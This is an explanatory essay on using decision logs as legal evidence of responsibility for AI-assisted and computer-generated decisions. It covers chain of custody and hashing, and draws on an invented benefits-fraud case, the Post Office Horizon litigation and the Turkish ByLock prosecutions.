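# AI decision logs as evidence of responsibility

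## What a record must show before it can assign responsibility

A decision log is a computer system's record of each decision it made or helped to make, and of the surrounding events. Such logs matter most for AI-assisted decisions, in which a person acts on an AI system's output or is meant to check it. When one of these decisions does harm, courts, regulators and auditors use the log to establish who did what. The operator, the organisation that runs the system, usually holds the log and may well be one of the parties under investigation.

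In an invented case, a benefits agency uses an AI system to look for fraud. At 14:07 on 12 May 2026, the system flags a woman's housing claim, and at 14:09 a benefits officer stops her payment. The flag is wrong because the system has confused her with a previous tenant at the same address. By the time the agency corrects the mistake, she has lost her home.

An investigator will want to know what the system produced, such as a score, category or reason, and which version of the model produced it. They will also want to know what the officer saw, because the system may have calculated a 62 per cent probability of fraud while the officer's screen showed only a red banner. They will ask whether the officer could stop a payment alone or whether the agency's rules required a supervisor to approve it. They will also ask who had received warnings that the system made this kind of error, and when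 each of these things happened.

### Knowledge as an element of responsibility

A log of outputs shows what the system did, but not what the people using it knew at the time. Suppose the company that sold the software emailed the agency's service manager on 4 May to warn that the system was wrongly flagging people at addresses with a recent change of tenant. The manager forwarded the email to the officers on 11 May, and one officer opened it on 13 May, the day after stopping a payment. If the officer had opened it on 11 May, the case against them would look quite different, but the log of outputs would be the same.

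The date matters because liability often depends on what a person knew at the time. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for US states, distinguishes acting knowingly from acting recklessly, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and from acting negligently, which means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. Civil courts make similar distinctions. In a negligence claim, the court asks what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have known and done, so ignorance is not always a defence. English law requires more for misfeasance in public office, a deliberate abuse of official power. The official must have known that the act was unlawful and would probably cause harm, or have been recklessly indifferent to both. Some liability is strict and requires no proof of knowledge.

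In the benefits case, the officer did not know of the fault on 12 May. It is arguable whether the officer should have known. That depends on factors such as how many emails arrived that day and whether the agency had told staff to read system warnings before handling claims. The manager is in a worse position because the manager had known of the fault for eight days and left the system running.

A log can record that a message arrived, that someone opened it, or that a warning stayed on a screen for four seconds before the officer clicked past it, but it cannot record a state of mind. A court infers knowledge from those events, and the inference can be wrong, since people open emails they do not read. This is a good reason to log the events themselves, because a field that reads "officer informed: yes" gives a court somebody's conclusion without the facts behind it.

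### Four qualities of a record

Even if a log contains the right events, the other side can still challenge it as a record. Duranti and Stanfield (2021), in *Electronic Evidence and Electronic Signatures*, describe authenticity as the quality of being what something purports to be, and they treat integrity as part of it. For a decision log, it helps to assess authenticity, integrity, completeness and reliability separately, because a log can fail on any one of them and pass on the rest.

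| Quality | Meaning | A log that fails on this quality alone |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The record is what the party presenting it says it is | The agency hands over the log of its training system and labels it as the log of the live one |
| Integrity | Nobody has altered the record since the system made it | After the complaint, someone changes the time of the officer's decision from 14:09 to 14:31 |
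| Completeness | Nothing that the system should have recorded is missing | The system never recorded which warnings appeared on the officer's screen |
| Reliability | The system was recording correctly at the time | The server's clock ran twenty minutes slow all month |

These requirements overlap. If someone had deleted the warnings afterwards, the log would fail on integrity as well as completeness. But the four failures in the table call for different checks. An investigator can catch the mislabelled training log by tracing the file back to the server it came from, and the slow clock by comparing the log with another system that recorded the same event, such as the payment system. Handling the file carefully after its export would not reveal either problem.

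### Admissibility and weight

Admissibility is whether a court will consider the evidence at all, and weight is how much the evidence then counts. A judge may admit the agency's log but give little weight to its times because of the slow clock. Under guidelines that the Council of Europe adopted in 2019 for civil and administrative cases, which Duranti and Stanfield quote, courts should evaluate electronic evidence in the same way as any other kind.

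What a party must prove also depends on what it is using the record for. Duranti and Stanfield give the example of an email. A party may offer it only to prove that two people were in contact, in which case its content hardly matters. If the supposed sender denies writing it, the party relying on it has to find circumstantial evidence of who did. Similarly, the agency could use the decision log's 14:07 entry to prove that the system raised a flag, even though the flag was wrong. The error would matter if the agency used the entry to prove that the woman committed fraud.

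### Chain of custody, step by step

Chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. Concern about custody goes back at least to ancient Rome, where officials called quaestores guarded the state's records. Duranti and Stanfield write that most of these records were on wax tablets, which were as easy to change as a digital file, so people who relied on the records had to trust the quaestores.

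ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), is the international reference for digital evidence. It is a general framework that leaves admissibility and weight to national law. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes consensus standards for forensic examiners, provides more detailed and more recent guidance. In August 2026, the US standards institute NIST added version 2.1 of SWGDE's data-copying guide to its registry of forensic standards.

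The examiner first identifies potential evidence by searching for it, recognising it and documenting it. In the benefits case, this includes the AI system's log, the evidence about the warning on the email server, and the officer's permissions in the case-management system. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Computer Forensic Acquisition* also tells examiners to consider the documentation needed to understand the data. For example, a court cannot interpret the value 1 in a column headed "rev" until someone explains whether "rev" stands for "reviewed" or "revision".

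In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, collection means gathering the physical devices, and acquisition means copying them. A benefits agency needs its server every day, so the examiner skips collection and makes a copy.

The copying should change the original as little as possible. With a detached hard drive, examiners use a write-blocker, a device or program that lets them read the drive but not write to it. They can't guarantee that a running server will stay unchanged. SWGDE warns that accessing a live system can change file dates and that data may change during copying, an effect called smear. Examiners should therefore record exactly what happened, including the tool, its version number and any errors. Often a software supplier holds the log and sends it by email or download link. In that case, SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Evidence Collection* advises the recipient to hash the file on arrival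 and keep the original email or the full link, because such links soon expire.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Running it again on the same file gives the same characters, but changing one digit of a timestamp in the log gives a completely different set. *Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022), NIST's guidance for evidence handlers, recommends hashing a file as close to collection as possible and storing the hash separately, where people with access to the evidence cannot alter it. Otherwise, someone could change the file and replace the old hash with a new one. Older methods such as MD5 and SHA-1 are riskier because an attacker can construct two different files with the same hash. Guttman and colleagues accept them where necessary but prefer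 newer methods, and SWGDE recommends using more than one.

Next the examiner seals the copy, in a numbered bag if it is on a disc or behind access controls if it is on a server. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), a statutory code in force since October 2025, requires laboratories to secure exhibits so that nobody can tamper with them undetected. An inadequate seal can be grounds for refusing an exhibit. The code covers forensic work for the criminal courts, so it would not apply to an agency's own technicians exporting a log for a benefits tribunal.

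From then on, every handover goes into the custody record. SWGDE's minimum is a unique identification of the item, the names of the person giving it and the person or facility receiving it, the date and time, and the purpose. The Forensic Science Regulator adds the item's location, down to the shelf, and details of its eventual release or destruction. In *Continuity*, guidance for its own prosecutions, Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, asks investigators to account for all the time an exhibit was in their possession.

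The examiner hashes the copy again before analysis, compares the result with the first hash, and then works on a duplicate. If the hashes match, the copy is identical to what the investigator collected, and Guttman and colleagues conclude that the traditional legal preference for originals over copies no longer applies.

### A custody record for one log file

The record for the benefits agency's log might look like this. The item is BEN-01, a file of 48,211 lines from the live fraud-detection system, and its SHA-256 hash begins 9f3c71ae. Times are in British Summer Time, and every handover was in person.

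| Date and time | From | To | Purpose and location | Hash or seal check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June, 10:20 | Priya Nair, database administrator, who exported the file | Tom Hale, investigator | Evidence for the investigation; agency data centre | Hale computes 9f3c71ae at 10:24 and seals the disc in bag 0417 |
| 15 June, 15:30 | Tom Hale | Joan Obi, evidence custodian | Storage; evidence room, shelf B4 | Seal 0417 intact |
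| 22 June, 09:05 | Joan Obi | Sam Lindqvist, examiner | Analysis; laboratory 2 | Seal 0417 intact; hash at 09:20 matches |
| 22 June, 16:45 | Sam Lindqvist | Joan Obi | Return to storage; shelf B4 | Hash at 16:30 matches; new seal 0533 |

At 10:31 on the first day Hale also emailed the full hash to the claimant's solicitor and the agency's lawyer. Without that email, the only copy of the hash would be in Hale's own notes, and the agency could suggest that Hale had changed both the file and the notes. Hale should also be ready to explain the five hours between the data centre and the evidence room, even though the seal and the later hashes make interference with the file very unlikely.

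If Lindqvist's check on 22 June had failed, the evidence would not necessarily have been lost, because a single damaged bit on the disc can change the whole hash. Guttman and colleagues suggest replacing the damaged file from a second copy, or using separate hashes of smaller blocks to narrow down which part of the file is suspect. If neither is possible, the examiner has to use the custody record and the security of the storage to judge whether the change was an accident.

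### What a matching hash proves

The hash matches on 22 June prove, for practical purposes, that the file is the one Hale hashed at 10:24 on 15 June, because two different files will not share a SHA-256 hash by chance.

The hashes cannot show whether anyone changed the log in the 34 days before Hale made them. From 12 May to 15 June the log sat on the server of the agency, the organisation with the most to lose. If an administrator had deleted the entry for the supplier's warning on 20 May, Hale would have hashed a file without it, and every later check would still match. Guttman and colleagues list changes made before hashing first among the weak points in the chain of custody. Forensic examiners cannot repair such changes afterwards. The operator has to prepare by having the system hash entries as it writes them, for example in chains where each hash also covers the one before. ISO/IEC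 calls this planning before an incident "forensic readiness" and leaves it outside the standard.

A log entry can be false even if the hash matches. If the system filled in "reviewed by officer" automatically whenever someone closed a case, that phrase was in the 12 May log when Hale hashed it and will still be there at trial, whether or not the officer read any of the claim.

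## The Post Office Horizon system: a good audit store that was not consulted

Horizon is the computer system that Britain's Post Office introduced across its branches in 2000 to handle counter sales and accounts. ICL, which Fujitsu later absorbed, designed it, and Fujitsu ran it. Subpostmasters, who run branches under contract to the Post Office, used it to sell stamps, take household bill payments and hand out cash for banks.

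At the end of each trading period of four or five weeks, Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have, and the subpostmaster counted what was there. When the count was short, the Post Office generally blamed the subpostmaster and demanded the difference. It suspended or dismissed some subpostmasters and prosecuted others, using Horizon's figures as evidence. In the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the government accepts that courts wrongly convicted hundreds of subpostmasters on false evidence, and that faults in Horizon were the cause.

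Alan Bates and more than 500 others sued the Post Office. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser ruled on how the system worked and left each person's accounts for later trials. He found that the first version, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust", and that the second, in use until 2017, was only slightly better. He also found a material risk during both periods that Horizon itself had caused a branch's shortfall. Even the Post Office's expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had left lasting errors in branch accounts.

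### Audit data and management data

Fujitsu kept a full record of what happened on Horizon in an audit store. The store was "write once, read many", meaning that the system writes each entry once, nobody should be able to change it afterwards, and people can read it any number of times. Only the audit data included the keys that someone had pressed at the branch counter. The Post Office's expert called it a "gold standard" for branch accounts, and Fraser agreed.

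Post Office staff could not open the audit store themselves and had to send Fujitsu a request, known as an ARQ. For everyday work they used Credence, a management information system that the Post Office adopted in 2009 and that used transaction data from Horizon. Credence held sales and other transactions but not keystrokes. Angela van den Bogerd, a Post Office director, told the court in a written statement that Credence recorded all keystrokes, and a colleague corrected this in the witness box.

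The two experts agreed that the Post Office did not consult the full audit data before deciding what to do about a discrepancy. Its barrister argued that it was unrealistic to "crack open" a sealed store hundreds of times a day. Since 2006 the Post Office had sent branches more than 100,000 transaction corrections a year. These are adjustments its central accounting staff make when a branch's figures don't match those of a bank or other client. The subpostmasters' expert accepted that checking the audit data for every correction would be too slow and expensive.

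Fraser accepted that too, but thought it missed the point. The store was sealed against changes, and reading the data did not alter it. He held that the Post Office should have consulted the store whenever a subpostmaster disputed the accounts, and certainly before suspending, dismissing or prosecuting anyone. That seems right, because somebody in a dispute already doubts the management data, and more of it cannot settle the matter.

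### The Lepton reversal

On 4 October 2012, a customer at the counter of the Lepton branch in West Yorkshire withdrew £80 with a bank card, used it to pay a British Telecom phone bill of £76.09 and took £3.91 in change. The branch's main connection had apparently failed that morning, and Horizon was running over mobile phone networks. The Post Office's *Horizon Spot Review*, a response of about 2013 to the subpostmaster's complaint, set out what the system logs showed.

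At about 10:32 the bank approved the withdrawal. The counter then tried four times to save the whole transaction to the data centre. One attempt worked, but the confirmation never reached the branch, which recorded four failures. Horizon logged the user out. When the user logged in again at 10:37, Horizon ran a recovery process that cancelled the bill payment and the change but kept the £80 withdrawal, because the bank had already taken the money from the customer's account. Horizon's accounts now showed that the customer had £80 in cash and an unpaid bill. The subpostmaster said the customer had left with £3.91 and a stamped bill.

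The Post Office sent the branch a transaction correction for £76.09. The subpostmaster paid it but denied reversing the payment. He hired a forensic accountant because he thought his reputation was at stake.

Helen Rose, a fraud analyst at the Post Office, looked into it. Rose (2013) explains in *Horizon data, Lepton SPSO 191320* that Credence "clearly" showed that the user JAR001, the subpostmaster, had made the reversal at 10:37. Credence also classed it as an "existing reversal", which requires a clerk to enter the original transaction's number. Rose told colleagues she had been confident the branch had done it. She then asked Gareth Jenkins, an engineer at Fujitsu, who checked the underlying data and found code 118, which meant the recovery process had made the reversal.

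Jenkins also warned her that this might not be easy to see in the standard spreadsheet Fujitsu supplied in response to an ARQ. So an investigator's answer depended on which of the three records of the event they opened.

| Record | Who could get it | What it showed about the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | Post Office staff, directly | JAR001 made a reversal of the type that clerks enter by hand |
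| Standard audit spreadsheet | Post Office security staff, by request to Fujitsu | A reversal, with a recovery event at the same time in a separate file |
| Raw logs | Fujitsu engineers | The system made the reversal during recovery |

The standard spreadsheet matters because the Post Office used it in court. In her *Email chain from Helen Rose to Angela Van-Den-Bogerd, Elaine Spencer* (2013), Rose worried that if staff did not know which extra reports to ask for, "we would not be giving a true picture". Requesting audit data was therefore not always enough, because someone also had to know what the codes meant. Rose found out because she happened to ask Jenkins before the spreadsheet arrived.

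Rose recommended giving system reversals their own code in both Credence and the audit spreadsheet. Jenkins had told her that adding a column to the spreadsheet would be relatively simple. Six years later, van den Bogerd told the court that she did not believe anyone had acted on the recommendation.

By then the Post Office had known of the problem for years. In an internal email published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a manager passed Rose's report to a colleague and mentioned a "remote possibility" of a problem with using the data. In a letter dated 25 July 2013, also published by the Inquiry, the Post Office's lawyers told solicitors in a Truro Crown Court prosecution that they had reviewed the case in light of new material, having received Rose's report.

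### What the logs could not settle at Lepton

Even the raw logs did not fully show what Horizon had told the subpostmaster. The Post Office responded that he must have known about the reversal, because Horizon would have asked him whether to retry or cancel, printed three copies of a receipt for the disconnected session, and printed another receipt after the recovery. The four attempts to save the transaction support the point about the retry message. But Jenkins found no trace of the disconnection receipt in the event log, and he told Rose that the counter might have crashed, in which case the clerk might not have been told what to do. The logs showed that Horizon had produced a receipt after the recovery, but not what was on it. The sample receipts that the Post Office attached to its response came from a test system.

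The money was also in dispute. If the subpostmaster had kept the cash for the bill, his till should have been £76.09 over, and the Post Office pointed to a surplus of around £63 that day. On that view, the correction only moved money that belonged to British Telecom, but Fraser concluded that the Post Office had taken money it was not entitled to. The branch's cash declarations are weak evidence either way, because two made a little over a minute apart that afternoon put the till £1,237.16 short and then £64.84 over.

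Jenkins and Rose both thought Horizon had behaved as it should. Fraser called this "entirely wrong", because an accounting system should not leave either the customer or the subpostmaster out of pocket.

The timestamps in the records also need care. Rose's report, which Fraser quoted, puts the payment at 10:42, five minutes after its own reversal. This looks like a slip for 10:32. The raw logs show 09:32, because they used Greenwich Mean Time and Britain was still on summer time. Fraser noted a general one-hour difference between Fujitsu's timestamps and Credence's. The difference does little harm if everyone knows about it, but a subpostmaster trying to match an event in the branch to a line in a log might not know.

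### Changes to Credence and charges for audit data

Credence was also weak as evidence because people could change it without proper checks. In March 2011 the accountants Ernst & Young reported that developers at Logica, an outside supplier, could put their own uncontrolled changes into the live system. Those changes could affect both the Credence software and the data that the Post Office used as "audit evidence". The records were inadequate to link each change to a request. Several users, some of them on generic accounts, could also change the design of reports without testing, approval or a documented request.

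Ernst & Young described a risk of deliberate or accidental manipulation but did not report that anyone had falsified a branch's figures. The weakness is serious for a court even without proof of tampering, because the chain of custody for a Credence printout began only when someone downloaded the data.

Cost was one reason for relying on it anyway. Fujitsu's contract covered a certain number of audit requests each year, and Fujitsu charged for any more. The charges discussed at the trial were hundreds of pounds per request, although the parties could not agree on exact figures. Some Post Office documents suggested that the charges had discouraged requests. The Lepton subpostmaster said that the Post Office's finance centre had refused to obtain the transaction data because of the cost. The Post Office responded that it asked for logs only when this was "proportionate" and other information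 could not resolve the issue.

Fraser did not accept the charges as an excuse for not consulting the audit data where people stood to lose their livelihoods. He called the data the best evidence available and said that consulting it was "obvious common sense". Avoiding the charge sounds reasonable when the log might cost several times the £76.09 in dispute, but the Post Office was also deciding whether the subpostmaster could be trusted, and its own contract set the price.

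### Fujitsu's access to branch accounts

The subpostmasters also claimed that other people could change their accounts. Fraser found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit and delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. Horizon's chief architect confirmed that an inserted transaction could look as though the subpostmaster had made it. Post Office staff could also insert transactions, but only while in the branch. According to Fraser, Fujitsu had tried to keep the extent of its powers from the court until shortly before the trial, and as a result the Post Office had made misleading public statements.

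Whether Fujitsu's staff had altered any particular account was much harder to establish, because of what Fujitsu had logged:

- Before 2009, there were no logs of what privileged users did. These are staff whose accounts give them unusually wide powers over a system.
- From 2009 to July 2015, the logs recorded only when a privileged user logged on and off.
- After July 2015 the logs held more, but the experts agreed that they were still not a useful source of evidence about remote access.

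The experts counted 2,175 uses of the APPSUP role between 2009 and 2019, roughly one every working day. Someone with that role could do more or less anything to the accounts. Fujitsu's whole third-line support team had held it for many years, although internal documents said they should not. Fujitsu documented some remote alterations on change forms, but staff filled in a significant number of these after making the change, and in many cases the person who requested the change was also meant to monitor it.

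A subpostmaster who suspected that Fujitsu had changed the accounts in 2006 would have no log of privileged users' actions to prove it, and the Post Office would have none to rule it out. As the operator, the Post Office could have asked Fujitsu to keep such a log, and a subpostmaster could not, so it seems fair that the gap should count against the Post Office.

Remote access also limits what the audit store can prove. A write-once store protects an entry only after it arrives. If an engineer had inserted a transaction under a subpostmaster's name before then, the store would have preserved the wrong name. Fraser also mentioned gaps and duplicate entries in the store among the failures explored at trial. The store was much better evidence than Credence, but a court would still need to ask how each entry had got there.

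### Subpostmasters' own logs and the missing dispute button

Subpostmasters could see their branch's transaction and event logs for 42 days, later 60, and could print them only on the till roll. A Post Office witness used the size of the courtroom to show how long one busy day's printout would be. A subpostmaster who received a correction months after the event might therefore have nothing to check it against. The experts agreed that, even with the logs, subpostmasters could not trace the causes of some discrepancies without the Post Office's help.

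Subpostmasters could not record in Horizon that they disagreed with its figures. The system had no dispute button, and its chief architect said this was "by design". To open for the next trading period, a subpostmaster had to complete a statement based on Horizon's figures. They had to make good a shortfall of under £150 straight away. If it was larger, they could pay immediately or "settle centrally", which meant asking the Post Office for time to pay. They could ring a helpline to complain, but Horizon did not record the call, and the Post Office treated the amount as a debt.

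The accounts therefore showed subpostmasters accepting shortfalls that they were disputing on the phone. The Post Office's witnesses wrote that subpostmasters "chose to accept" the figures, and the Post Office argued in court that the signed statements had the legal force of agreed accounts. Fraser rejected the argument because nobody can agree to an entry they have no way to refuse. He also noted that, by the Post Office's own figures, almost one in four disputed corrections involving the bank Santander had been wrong.

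A field for disputes would have recorded that a certain subpostmaster had said on a certain date that the figure was wrong. It would not have shown who was right, but a manager, or later a court, would have known from it that there was something to investigate.

### The presumption that the computer was working

In criminal cases in England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on a statement in a computer-produced document to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault did not affect the document's accuracy.

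In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement. It argued that most computer errors were either obvious or the result of bad data entry, and that someone who had only received a printout might be unable to vouch for the computer that produced it. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the presumption replaced it in 2000, the year Horizon reached the branches. Under the presumption, if the defence can show that the software may not have been working correctly, the prosecution has to prove that it was.

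In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the rule. It was cautious because a great many prosecutions now use computer evidence, including those for rape, fraud and large numbers of driving offences. If Parliament restored section 69 unchanged, prosecutors might have to prove the reliability of every phone and email server. The ministry therefore proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, including AI output, and to exclude material that a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. In the invented benefits case, the reform would cover the fraud flag but not the supplier's warning email.

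That distinction may be hard to make in practice. In Credence, the Lepton reversal looked like a clerk's action, but the software had done it.

An article in Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* series makes the strongest argument against the presumption, which is that a defendant can rebut it only with evidence that is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system. Fujitsu held incident tickets and a log of known errors for Horizon, and in February 2006 one of its staff wrote that a problem "has been around for years". A subpostmaster on trial that year would have needed that note but had no way of knowing it existed. Even in the civil case, with lawyers and experts on both sides, Fujitsu handed over about 5,000 entries from its known error log months after the trial had ended.

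Reformers disagree about what should replace the presumption. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed amending the Victims and Courts Bill to bring back section 69. According to the explanatory note published by UK Parliament, prosecutors would have to give a reasonable demonstration that the hardware and software were reliable, which the defence could examine and challenge. The legal academics Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) argue in their *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* that section 69 is as outdated as the presumption, because probabilistic AI systems now produce evidence too. According to Computer Weekly, the Law Society wants regular review and disclosure of a system's technical standards and performance, and says the government should consider similar safeguards in civil cases.

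The Lepton case suggests that restoring section 69 would not be enough. Fujitsu's engineer and the Post Office's analyst both believed that Horizon had worked properly that day. They could honestly have certified this under section 69, and the court would still have received a Credence printout that implicated the wrong person. Disclosing the raw logs behind the printout and the meaning of each code would have helped the defence more.

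Peers debated the Chakrabarti amendment on 11 February 2026 (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Early in the year, the minister Lord Stockwood said that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. When the Lords returned to the subject on 10 March, one critic of the presumption conceded that it would stay in place and that they would have to come back to it "some other time" (Hansard). In September 2026 the ministry was still promising on its web page to publish a summary of the responses it had received by April 2025. By early December the government had apparently not decided to replace the presumption.

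The public inquiry into the scandal has also taken longer than planned. It published the first volume of its final report, on the human impact and on compensation, in July 2025. In mid-2026 the news site Post Office Scandal reported, in *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026), that the inquiry would be sending warning letters to people it might criticise until at least 31 August, and possibly into the autumn. The remaining volumes could not appear before September and would probably come later. The police are waiting for them before recommending any charges to prosecutors.

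## ByLock in Turkey: server logs treated as proof of intent

ByLock was an encrypted messaging app that anyone could download from Google's app store between early 2014 and early 2016. Turkish courts treated proof of its use as enough to convict a person of membership of an armed terrorist organisation, which carries five to ten years in prison. Like the subpostmasters, the defendants could not see the data behind the accusation. Unlike the Post Office, the Turkish courts also used the data to decide what each defendant had known and intended.

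On 15 July 2016 a group within the Turkish armed forces attempted a coup, and more than 250 people died. The government blamed the movement of Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim cleric living in the United States, and prosecuted its followers as members of a terrorist organisation. The movement denies involvement. Investigators believed its members had used ByLock to communicate in secret.

In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights examined the conviction of a schoolteacher from Kayseri. Police arrested him in September 2016, and in March 2017, at the end of the first hearing, a court sentenced him to six years and three months in prison. Besides his alleged use of ByLock, the prosecution relied on his deposits at a bank linked to the movement and his membership of a teachers' union and an association. The government accepted that the other evidence would not have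 been enough without ByLock, which Yalçınkaya said he had never used.

### What a connection was supposed to prove

Under Turkish case law, a person is a member of an armed organisation only if they have an "organic link" with it, normally shown by continuous, varied and intense activity. They must also know that the organisation aims to commit crimes and share that aim.

In September 2017 the Court of Cassation, Turkey's highest court for criminal appeals, upheld a ruling that only members of the organisation used ByLock. It held that the date of a connection, the internet address it came from and the number of connections were enough to show that someone belonged to the network. It considered message content useful mainly for working out the person's rank. The appeal court in Yalçınkaya's case added that a man with his education and job could be expected to know the organisation's purpose.

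The messages recovered from ByLock are good evidence that the movement used the app, but much weaker evidence that nobody else did. The National Intelligence Agency (MİT) reported that about 15 million of the 17 million messages it had recovered concerned the organisation. Police identified 53 of the first 100 users, who included Gülen's private secretary and 15 former police intelligence officers. But the MİT also counted 215,092 registrations, and download sites showed between 500,000 and a million downloads. Two experts whose report Yalçınkaya submitted found that other messaging apps shared many of ByLock's supposedly distinctive features, such as automatic deletion.

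### From the server to the courts

The MİT obtained the data in early 2016 from ByLock's main server in Lithuania. It never disclosed exactly how, citing the need for confidentiality.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | The MİT accesses the server |
| May 2016 | The MİT has shared data with the police and other institutions by this date, including the internet addresses of people who had connected |
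| 6 September 2016 | Police arrest Yalçınkaya, whom they have identified as a ByLock user |
| 24 October 2016 | The MİT circulates an 88-page technical report on the app |
| 9 December 2016 | An Ankara magistrate's court orders the copying and examination of the raw data |
| 16 December 2016 | Prosecutors pass the database to the organised crime police |
| 21 March 2017 | The Kayseri court convicts Yalçınkaya |
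| 24 March 2017 | The MİT sends an updated list of 129,862 users |

The authorities copied the disk and computed a hash only after the MİT had handed it to prosecutors in December 2016, and then locked one copy in a safe. The hash can reveal changes made after that point, but the MİT had already held the data for most of a year, decrypted much of it and concluded that only members used the app. A Dutch IT company that studied the MİT's report found no hash values or audit trail in it for checking the earlier period.

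A judge could not have read the raw data directly. The police built a program to extract each user's records from the database, so the courts saw only reports based on its output.

### The rule on copies

As a safeguard, Article 134 of Turkey's Code of Criminal Procedure requires investigators who seize a computer or its logs to back up all the data, give a copy to the suspect or the suspect's lawyer, and sign a record of having done so.

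The Turkish courts held that the MİT had collected the data lawfully under its own intelligence legislation, and the Kayseri court added that the code did not apply in Lithuania. In their view, Article 134 governed only what happened after the handover, and the magistrate's order satisfied it. Yalçınkaya still did not receive a copy of the raw data. In 2020 the police explained that they could not sort the data by user without processing it first, and that it contained information about many other suspects.

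Yalçınkaya's file held a series of summaries. The first police report listed his phone number, a ByLock user number (408783) and the colour "orange", without explaining where the information came from or what the colour meant. A later report was a one-page table. His lawyer asked the trial court to find out how the authorities had obtained and deciphered the data, and to add any records specific to Yalçınkaya, but the court refused. The appeal court commissioned a digital forensics expert but rejected a request for a second opinion from a panel of three. When Yalçınkaya asked the Court of Cassation for the server logs and an independent review, it upheld the conviction without commenting on the request.

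A defence expert would have had good reason to question the connection evidence. The appeal court's expert counted 380 connections to a ByLock address on six dates, which the European Court's judgment places between August 2014 and January 2015. But the police dated Yalçınkaya's first identified connection to 3 October 2015. Somebody may have written down the wrong year, and the raw records would have shown whether that happened. Police also never found the phone that had supposedly made the connections.

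The best evidence against Yalçınkaya came in October 2020, two years after his last ordinary appeal. According to a new police report, user 408783 had sent one message, on 20 June 2015, which read "Hello, I am Yüksel Yalçınkaya". This makes it considerably more likely that the account was his, but ByLock did not verify its users' identities, so someone else could have typed the name. The message is also earlier than the first connection the police had identified, possibly because the traffic records they used could not show connections through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's internet address. Nobody produced the message at the trial, so nobody could test any of this there.

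An operator can avoid the problem that the Turkish police described by designing its decision log so that each person's entries can be separated and handed over without exposing other people. The accused also needs to know how the operator made the extract, and an independent expert should be able to repeat the extraction on the full log. Otherwise the accused has only the operator's word that nothing relevant was left out.

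### The 11,480 redirected phone numbers

A user number on the server did not by itself identify a person. The journalist Umar Farooq reported in *Boston Review* that about 40,000 users were easy to identify because they had used their real names or identified themselves in messages. Whoever ran the server regularly wiped its logs, so investigators could not simply look up the other users' addresses.

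The MİT identified nine internet addresses that the ByLock server had used. Investigators then searched the customer traffic records that Turkish phone and internet companies must keep, and matched each connection to those addresses with a mobile or broadband subscriber. Farooq put the result at around 102,000 phone numbers.

The method depended on the assumption that a phone would contact the server only if its owner was using ByLock. But some other apps, mainly religious ones, contained software called Mor Beyin ("Purple Brain"), which made the phone contact the ByLock server in the background. The phone company therefore recorded a connection to ByLock when the user was only using a prayer app or a music player.

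On 27 December 2017 the Ankara chief prosecutor's office announced that this had happened to 11,480 mobile subscribers, according to Cumhuriyet's *Course of trials will alter following ByLock statement from Chief Prosecution*. The European Court gives the same figure and says the authorities removed these people from the user list the next day. The prosecutor said he would seek the release of about 1,000 who were in prison, if there was no other evidence against them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ankara prosecutor demands release of 1,000 FETÖ suspects after Bylock investigation*. Prosecutors believed a former employee of the state scientific research council had written the software. The Constitutional Court says the movement developed it to hide real users among innocent people and make the evidence less reliable.

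One of those affected was Emre İper, an employee of the newspaper Cumhuriyet. Cumhuriyet's *Chief prosecution hampering release* reports that, before the indictment, the prosecutor had an expert opinion that there was no trace of ByLock ever having been on İper's phone. The prosecutor charged him anyway. An IT engineer later told the court that a music app called Freezy had redirected the phone. By the time of the announcement, İper had spent 266 days in detention, according to the news site Bianet.

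Experts commissioned by the Turkish authorities in 2020 said that traffic data from these accidental connections looked different from ordinary ByLock traffic. If so, the records already contained evidence that could have cleared people like İper, who had no access to it.

The Court of Cassation did learn from the mistake. In April 2019 it quashed a conviction because investigators had traffic records but no user number, and so could not rule out an accidental connection. The different records supported quite different conclusions:

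| Record | What it could show | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Phone company's traffic data | A device on this subscriber's line contacted a ByLock address | Whether the person had ByLock, or another app made the connection |
| User number on the server | Someone had registered an account | Who that was |
| Decrypted messages | What someone wrote from the account, and to whom | Who was typing, unless the content or other evidence identified them |

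The same gaps can appear in an office system. In the invented benefits case, a log entry might show that the officer's account stopped the payment at 14:09. But the officer may have left the computer unlocked, a colleague may have borrowed the password, or an automatic process may have been running under the officer's name. The log should therefore record the account, the device, how the user signed in and whether a person or a program triggered the action in separate fields, because a single "decided by" field would hide the uncertainty. An investigator can combine these details with shift records or door passes to decide who was at the keyboard.

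### What the Grand Chamber decided

In September 2023, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated Yalçınkaya's rights to a fair trial and freedom of association, as well as the rule against punishment without law.

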